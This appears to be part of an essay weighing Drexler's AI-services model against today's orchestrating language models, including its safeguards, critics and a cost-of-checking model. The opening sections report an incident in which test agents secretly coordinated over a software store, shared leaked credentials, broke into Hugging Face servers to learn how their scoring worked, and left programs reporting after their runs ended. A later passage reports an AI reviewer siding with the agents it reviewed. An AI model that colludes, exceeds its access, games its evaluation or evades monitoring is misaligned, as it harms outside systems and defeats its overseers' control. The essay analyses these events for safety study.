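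Some experiments could only succeed if an agent risked its own task. A few agents, for example, set up programs that would report, after the agent had shut down, how the scoring worked. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One agent, urged by the others to end its run early, wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

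On July 10, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents found ways into the company's servers, and hundreds of them stopped what they were doing to join in. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them took part. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the production programs that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

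Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the others on July 13, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents a week later.

METR judged that the agents' main goal was to find out how the test was scored. It had AI analysts label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

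| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR had no time to check these labels carefully, but they fit the rest of its account. Most agents seem to have joined to look for something useful, often without a clear idea of what.

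### One agent or a crowd?

The attackers behaved like one agent in several ways. They divided the work, pooled their discoveries and changed direction together when a better route appeared. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense without explanation, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

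The agents METR observed cooperated better than the self-interested helpers in the budget example. METR saw none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. An agent that reports on the scoring after its own run has ended gets nothing in return, so concern for its own task can't explain the report.

But they also had separate interests and sometimes got in each other's way. The agent that had proposed the reports on the scoring deleted its own reporting program minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high. Another announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Agents overwrote each other's files and complained about it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, which a single agent would have no need to do, and at least 19 published keys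 for checking the signatures.

The volunteers also gave up less than it first appears. Many had almost used up their budgets or believed that the grader would disqualify them anyway. Many agents reasoned like people in a crowd. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, citing the impossible task and "peers doing it". A few agents held back. One refused to take part in the attack. Another vetoed a plan to use email credentials from a hacked system to ask a dataset's owner for access. It regarded the email as unwanted contact or social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that had suggested it then dropped the idea.

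"Crowd" seems the better word, though its members were nearly identical and quickly organised themselves. They shared a problem, and solving it would have helped each of them pass a test. There is no sign that the group had a goal that none of its members had. The board did give the group a memory, however. After July 13, a later set of agents found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages, although most of the agents that had built it were gone.

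Drexler wrote that combinations of services could produce complex agent behaviour, that its unintended emergence "must be a real concern", and that how to avoid it needed further study. He also expected harmful interactions between services to be routine, so researchers would learn how such systems go wrong and people wouldn't suddenly face a powerful agent without that experience.

OpenAI had some of this experience before the attack, but routine failures teach people something only if the right people hear about them. Its agents had been leaving each other notes in the software store since May. OpenAI reports that on June 27 staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but those on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. After agents took control of the store and overloaded it, OpenAI replaced it on July 6, which erased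 the messages, and resumed testing the next day. By July 8, agents were communicating again. The people responsible for incident response hadn't realised how important the messages were.

In the case Drexler described, somebody connects services and the combination starts to behave like an agent. Here, OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, and they connected themselves. As designed, the test met two of Drexler's conditions, limited communication and no shared history. In practice, the agents got around the limits on communication through the shared software store. Training also gave them a shared history, because OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. Replacing the store removed the old messages but not whatever the model had learned from using them.

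OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training its models to work with subagents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off, and training then reinforced this. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, became much more common. If OpenAI is right, a model that practises being a good orchestrator or helper can also learn to look for partners that nobody assigned to it.

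This test used impossible tasks, very large budgets and disabled safeguards, so it was far from an ordinary deployment. In early experiments with the production harness and instructions, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a separate model review the tool calls from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, which supports Drexler's case for critics.

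METR had a less encouraging experience when it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the records. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission. A reviewer that shares its weights with the agent under review may thus give too much weight to the approval of that agent's collaborators. METR found no specific case of Sol lying, but couldn't rule it out.

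### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, doubted in 2022 that dividing a system into services would help at all. He expected that either the services would lack the core of intelligence and be of little use, or one of them would contain so much general intelligence that the whole alignment problem would reappear in it.

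The market-study system illustrates the objection, because nearly all of its general ability is in one component, the language model. Without the model, only a search engine and a place to run code would remain, and they couldn't write a study. Starting ten copies of the model doesn't divide its general ability, because each copy has all of it.

Drexler's 2019 report already contained a reply. He accepts that services can be fully general and considers the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in an opaque, unified agent. He argues that even then, people could use that agent's abilities to develop compact systems that can still learn generally but lack the information, skills and goals that would make them dangerous. Extracting a skill from a trained system may be easier than learning it again from experience.

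The disagreement is about whether great ability can be separated from dangerous goals. Soares seems to be right that the ability in today's orchestrators is all in one model. But that doesn't show that the model has goals of its own, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently still trying to pass a test. Drexler's remedy also requires that the compact system doesn't inherit the larger one's bad habits along with its skills. OpenAI was cautious about this after the attack, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

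## Is a coordinating model part of the services model or a departure from it?

Drexler's 2019 scheme of separate AI services already included a coordinator, though today's orchestrators may seem not to fit the scheme because nearly all of their ability is in one language model. He wrote that fully developed AI services would include "the service of coordinating and providing a seamless interface to other services". To its users, this service would look much like the obedient AGI agent that other writers hoped for. Someone who asked it for a study of the cargo-bike market would get the study without having to know which programs had searched, calculated and written.

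Drexler pointed out that a general agent would need a coordinator too, hidden inside it, to choose among its many skills.

### The coordinator of 2019

Drexler expected systems with broad abilities to work by directing narrower ones, as large organisations do. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers, and their manager needs only a little of each one's knowledge. He found the same division of labour inside a translation system that Noam Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. One component passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, these networks specialised in different aspects of language without anyone assigning the specialisms.

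For a whole economy of services, Drexler suggested that a coordinator could match tasks to services by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that also help memory systems find relevant notes. A common measure of how well a task q matches a service k is the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

Real embeddings contain tens to thousands of numbers, but this example uses two, the first for language and the second for arithmetic. The task of translating a table of sales figures might be (0.8, 0.6). A general translation service at (1, 0) scores 0.8, and a spreadsheet service at (0, 1) scores 0.6. A service for translating financial documents, at (0.7, 0.7), scores 0.99, so the coordinator selects it. If no service scores well, the coordinator can pass the task to a slower service that develops new services.

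A coordinator like this finds the right specialist and does little else. An orchestrating language model also defines the subtasks, writes the instructions, judges the results and often does much of the work itself. Drexler didn't rule that out, since he expected AI to automate project management and resource allocation in fields such as medical research. But he found it "difficult to imagine" one system generalising across the whole range of human knowledge, so he probably didn't expect the coordinator to be the most capable component.

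He relied on four features to keep the whole arrangement safe:

- Exposed structure: planning, evaluation and development happen in separate components, and people can see what passes between them.
- Separate development: the system that customers use is not the system that improves it.
- Replaceable parts: developers can test a component by itself, reuse it elsewhere, or exchange it for another.
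- Rival proposals: several independent systems suggest solutions, and others look for faults.

Rival proposals help only if the systems that make them are independent. Drexler mentions an argument that powerful AGI agents with the same knowledge and objectives would become effectively equivalent, so using one to check another would achieve little. He counts this against AGI agents and expects the services model to avoid the problem because it would naturally produce diverse systems.

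### One model for most of the jobs

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, a month after the report came out. When Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single kind of model could now translate, summarise, program and answer medical questions. He had argued that an AGI agent would be more complicated than a set of services because it would have to combine so many functions in one system. Language models already combined many of them, and he conceded that they undercut the argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had assumed, and that people would probably build them.

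Drexler still thought the services model fitted the facts quite well. Developers adapt a general model to a particular job with prompts and further training, so generality can make specialisation easier. He predicted that the most versatile services would work out what people want, coordinate other models, and evolve towards acting as "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". He expected these services to be easier to monitor and upgrade than a unitary agent, and to fail less badly because their goals would be limited and spread over many small steps.

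The prediction describes today's orchestrators quite well, but it makes the services model harder to test from the outside. If a service and an aligned agent behave the same way, a user can't tell which one is writing the market study. The difference has to be in how people organised the system and what happens when it goes wrong.

The open agency model, which Drexler also published in 2023, is a proposal for how to organise it. Suppose the owner of a bike shop wants to sell more bikes next spring:

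1. Several language models each write a plan.
2. Other models compare the plans and criticise them.
3. The owner chooses a plan with the critics' help.
4. Agents carry out limited steps, such as ordering 20 helmets by Friday for at most €600.
5. Separate monitors report on the results, and the owner revises the plan.

The owner discards most of the plans. A planner that secretly favoured one manufacturer would have to get its plan past the critics and the owner, and would then depend on other agents to carry it out.

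The proposal defines roles but doesn't specify which systems fill them. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and very capable models could in principle fill any or all of the roles. He therefore accepts the strong component that Soares worried about and relies on the relationships between roles to contain it. Containment is harder when copies of one model fill all the roles, because the critics will tend to miss what the planners miss. One reader of the proposal also objected that the goals of composite systems, from ant colonies to corporations, can be notoriously hard to change, so dividing up the work doesn't guarantee that people can redirect the system.

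### Generality as a specialised job

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, published in June 2025, Drexler saw orchestrating models as a sign that the services model was broadly right. He argued that being a generalist was becoming one specialised role among many. Large models would interpret requests and keep track of the context, while smaller ones supplied detailed knowledge and did most of the processing.

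Part of his argument was about the cost of training. The computing needed, C, is roughly proportional to the number of weights N times the amount of training text D. Developers get the best results by increasing D in proportion to N, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size:

$$C\propto N\times D,\qquad D\propto N\quad\Rightarrow\quad C\propto N^2$$

The budget for one model with 500 billion weights would therefore be enough for 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. The 100 models would have ten times as many weights in total as the single large model, and the 10,000 would have a hundred times as many.

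This calculation understates the cost of specialists. Drexler says that it leaves out the people needed to choose the specialisms, collect the data and check the results, and that companies have found it easier to scale up general models. The extra weights are also partly redundant, because every specialist that works with language has to learn grammar and basic facts again. A developer can train one general model and then sell it for almost every purpose.

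His example of orchestration in research is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. This is close to what he described in 2019. Anthropic's research system is further from that description because its lead agent and subagents are all general models from the same family.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* also warns that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities itself. A developer who tested only the model might therefore find nothing alarming. Drexler suggests filtering the orchestrator's training data so that the model knows less, and giving it selective access to outside sources of knowledge and skill. An orchestrator for a bike shop, for example, doesn't need to know how to break into a computer. But a developer who sells the same model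 for security work can't leave this knowledge out, and most shop owners couldn't afford to train their own orchestrator.

He also expects models to move from exchanging text to exchanging embeddings directly. This could weaken the safeguard of exposed structure, because an embedding is a list of several thousand numbers, which an owner can't read as they would a written task description.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares AI with large human projects. People have built spacecraft that reach the Moon, although nobody understood every part of the work and no single agent controlled it. He thinks AI systems could fill the same kinds of roles at a superhuman level without any "free-running agents". He also writes that bounded tasks don't create a drive to gain power. This is too strong as a general claim, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had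 bounded tasks and still collected credentials. It is more plausible under the conditions he set in 2019, where a system loses points for using resources and for harmful side effects. Drexler acknowledges that systems may game their objectives, but he regards this as a problem for engineering and governance, not an inevitable result of high ability.

### Why services might merge into one agent

Richard Ngo, who compiled the list of six agent properties, had discussed the services model with Drexler before the report came out. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that the services would stay separate. He argued that a powerful service is hard to make safe by itself, and that weak services are hard to combine into something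 that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo argued that some work is hard to divide among services. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how several services would share that job. He also observed that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a system that could learn new tasks quickly.

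Language models have largely confirmed the point about shared faculties, since the same weights translate, program and plan. The evidence on dividing up work is mixed. A market study is easy to divide by country, but in Anthropic's experience most coding is harder to divide.

Ngo was particularly worried about what he called an overseer, a service that combines the others to perform arbitrary tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably very long training episodes to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it was goal-oriented, it could use all the other services to pursue its goals. He guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer itself out of bounded services. In that case, their real disagreement would be about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one.

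Today's orchestrators do the job of Ngo's overseer, and he was right that developers would mostly build them as single general models. But little evidence has appeared that these models have long-term goals of their own.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had made a more general argument in the 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". A tool AI only supplies information, and a person decides what to do with it. Gwern argued that agents have an advantage over tools because they can act without waiting for a person and can become better at thinking. An agent can learn from the results of its actions which data to study, how long to compute, and when to use a database, outside software or the internet.

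Gwern's argument was a good forecast of how orchestrators work. A model that could only answer from its weights couldn't look for a missing French sales figure. But choosing what to look up doesn't require a goal beyond the task. In Shazeer's translation system, one component constantly chose which networks to use, and nobody would think it had long-term plans. Gwern's argument counts strongly against a world in which AI only answers questions, but Drexler wasn't proposing such a world, because his services include agents.

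### How long an owner keeps checking

Ngo and Gwern both thought that competition would push people out of the process. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another's execution of it. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and it may well give the combined system an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". The same could happen in a smaller business, where an owner who wants to make as much money as possible has little use for a pricing report every Monday if the orchestrator could run the shop.

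Shah and Ngo discussed this in 2019. Shah thought that keeping a person involved wouldn't slow a company down much, since AI would do most of the thinking and the person would only have to check its work. Ngo replied that this was equivalent to the AI acting alone while somebody held a finger over the stop button. He compared the AI's role to that of today's chief executives, and people's role to that of the board. Shah answered that people have significantly more control over chief executives than they would have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal. He agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky, and both thought a lot depended on how well complex work divides into parts.

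They also discussed time limits. Ngo asked whether a service with a bounded goal would seize extra resources if they helped. Shah said it would, but he hoped it would be unable to seize a lot of resources and use them before the time ran out. That hope looks weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers within days of starting to work together.

Drexler's answer depends on the kind of decision. He expected people to hand over tactical decisions, such as financial trades or the launch of defensive missiles, because acting slowly can mean a loss. Strategic decisions leave more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Even a leader in a hurry could choose from a short list of them by instinct.

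A simple condition shows when each side is right. Let p be the chance that a proposal contains a serious mistake, q the chance that the owner would notice it, L the loss that the mistake would cause her, and c the cost of checking, including the delay. Checking is worthwhile if

$$p\,q\,L>c$$

Suppose a check costs €10 and the owner notices 80% of mistakes.

| Decision | Chance of a mistake | Chance she notices it | Loss from a mistake | Average saving from a check |
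|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a price | 5% | 80% | €500 | €20 |
| Change a price, with a better model | 1% | 80% | €500 | €4 |
| Open a second shop | 1% | 80% | €50,000 | €400 |
| Open a second shop, with a model far better than she is | 1% | 1% | €50,000 | €5 |

With the better model, the owner saves money by no longer checking prices, but she should still decide about the second shop herself, as Drexler expected. In the last row, she understands so little of the proposal that checking it costs more than it saves, which puts her in the position of Ngo's chief executive.

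The condition leaves out some of the reasons for keeping control. Only the owner knows whether she wants a second shop, and the critics Drexler proposes could help her notice more mistakes. But L includes only her own losses. If the orchestrator lies to a supplier, as models did in the simulated businesses, the owner may profit. She then has no financial reason to check, unless the law makes her liable or she expects the supplier to find out.

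According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that a system with an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value, would be dangerous, and he considered it more relevant than other threats. They disagreed mainly about how strongly competition would push companies to build one.

### What companies have built and bought

One section of the 2019 report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", by which Drexler meant self-modifying agents in particular. Customers want someone or something to drive a car or prove a theorem, and he saw nothing in economic or military competition that required an agent with open-ended goals. But he expected scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions to encourage people to build one anyway.

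People clearly want systems that plan and act, but that doesn't show they want agents with open-ended goals. OpenClaw, which starts a model on a timer, became popular in early 2026, and Anthropic offers a research feature in which one model directs several others. Drexler expected such demand, and a market study or a weekly price check is still a limited job.

How AI developers use their own models is more informative, because Drexler's argument starts from the automation of AI research. OpenAI's researchers already give coding agents tasks that take hours, and the agents' success rate on these tasks rose during 2026.

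Drexler predicted that AI would gradually automate AI research, and the rising success rate fits that prediction. However, he expected the automation to come from diverse, specialised tools, and he kept the systems that develop AI separate from the products. A developer can sell the same general language model that helps to build the next one. If that model had an unnoticed bias, its work on training data or tests could pass the bias on to its successor.

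So far, Drexler's claim seems right about self-modifying agents, since there is little sign that customers are paying for them. It looks weaker as a claim that one general system has no great advantage over many specialised ones, because the leading developers have mostly invested in general systems. The hardest case is a general model with fixed weights and an open-ended instruction, such as to run a shop for profit. Drexler thought that the classic AGI agent would require conceptual breakthroughs, but a shop owner can set up an agent of this kind by writing a one-sentence instruction and giving the model a bank login. Even a small advantage over a bounded service could make such agents common.

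### What remains of the safeguards

When one general model does most of the jobs, some of Drexler's safeguards still work and others need repair.

| Safeguard | With one general model in most roles | How people could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed structure | Plans and handovers are text, but the model itself is opaque | Keep handovers in plain text and wait for approval of the plan |
| Separate development | The same training shapes every role, and the model may help build its successor | Train critics separately and let outsiders test the successor |
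| Replaceable parts | The owner can switch models, but this changes every role at once | Test a new model in each role before switching |
| Rival proposals | Copies write many proposals but share blind spots | Use models from different developers |
| Limited knowledge | The model knows far more than any one role requires | Restrict its tools and filter its training data |
| Human choice of strategy | Depends on the owner | Require approval for large decisions |

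A coordinating model keeps more of the services model's exposed structure than one might expect. Drexler assumed that individual components would be opaque and wanted people to control their inputs and outputs. Language models make this easier because they exchange instructions that anyone can read. The safeguard weakens if one model plans and acts in a single long run, with no handovers to inspect, or if agents find ways to communicate that nobody is monitoring.

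Switching models is also easy, often just a change of settings, and the memory store stays in place. Testing is a bigger problem. Drexler hoped that developers could test a component, such as a model of human preferences, without worrying that it had goals of its own and a reason to deceive them. But a general model being tested is the same component that will later plan and act, and newer models show more signs of recognising tests.

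Rival proposals are cheap to produce. The bike-shop owner could pay a second company today for a model that criticises the first model's plans. The two models would probably share fewer mistakes than copies of one model, but more than fully independent critics.

No owner can restore separate development, however. If OpenAI is right that its agents' habit of looking for unofficial partners grew out of their training with subagents, a model with that habit brings it to every role a user gives it. Developers could train critics on different data and for different objectives, and keep a model away from the tests that decide whether its successor is safe. They would lose some of the speed and savings that they get from using one model for everything.
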